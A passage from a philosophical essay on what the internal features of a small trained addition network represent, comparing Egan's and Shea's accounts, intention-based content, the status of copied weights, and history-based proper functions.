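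The features in the middle of the network raise a further difficulty. When the inputs are 9 and 5, the point on the circle for frequency 1 is at 60 degrees, with coordinates of about 0.5 and 0.87. These coordinates have as good a claim to be the features' mathematical content as the sum, 2, and arguably a better one, since the next layer of weights multiplies them directly. Egan's view allows both descriptions, one for each level of detail, but gives no independent reason to say that the features are really about 2 rather than about a cosine and a sine.

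It is also less clear what counts as an error. If a fault makes the network answer 3 for 9 and 5, we can say that an adder has misrepresented a sum, or that the mechanism now perfectly computes a slightly different function. To call it a faulty adder, we have to know how it should behave. We could learn that from its previous behaviour or from the people who rely on it, but not from the assignment of numbers.

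### What each view costs

If a network's content depends on people's intentions, that content is derivative, like the content of words. The word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats. Shea points out that thoughts can't get their content this way, because every thought would need a further thought to give it meaning. Artificial networks avoid this regress because the people who build and use them already have thoughts. But the account can't be extended to a rat's place cells, so anyone who accepts it for machines needs a different theory for brains. It also rules out from the start that a network could represent sums without anyone wanting sums from it, and that possibility is much of what made the adding network interesting.

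Copying poses a problem for theories that base a network's functions on its history. People usually train a network once and then run many copies of the file. The copies answer all the questions but have never received feedback. Shea's learning clause concerns a system's own disposition, so his theory has to either count the copies as the same system or let copying pass on functions, as reproduction does for animals. Either choice seems reasonable, but both imply that a builder who copies the weights from the trained network's file gets a network with functions from training, while a builder who calculates the same weights from Gromov's formula does not. Without records of how the two networks were made, nobody could tell which was which by examining them.

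Appealing to training history has the advantage of explaining why the features are there. An abstract in ECAP12 (2026), the programme of the twelfth European Congress of Analytic Philosophy, argues that proper functions form a natural kind defined by history, with reinforcement at its core. On this account, one mark of a proper function is a link between the function and the existence of the thing that has it. The circles in the trained network have such a link to the supplied answers, since training would not have built them without those answers, but not to telling the time, since they would be there even if nobody had ever used the network as a clock.

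For small arithmetic networks, variation between users is the least serious of these problems, because the intermediate features perform the same computation for the clockmaker and the musician. The features' dependence on users for their content is harder to dismiss. If the features represent numbers only because people use the tokens as numbers, then anyone who holds the deployment view has to accept the relabelling argument's main point, that training did not determine that the features represent numbers.
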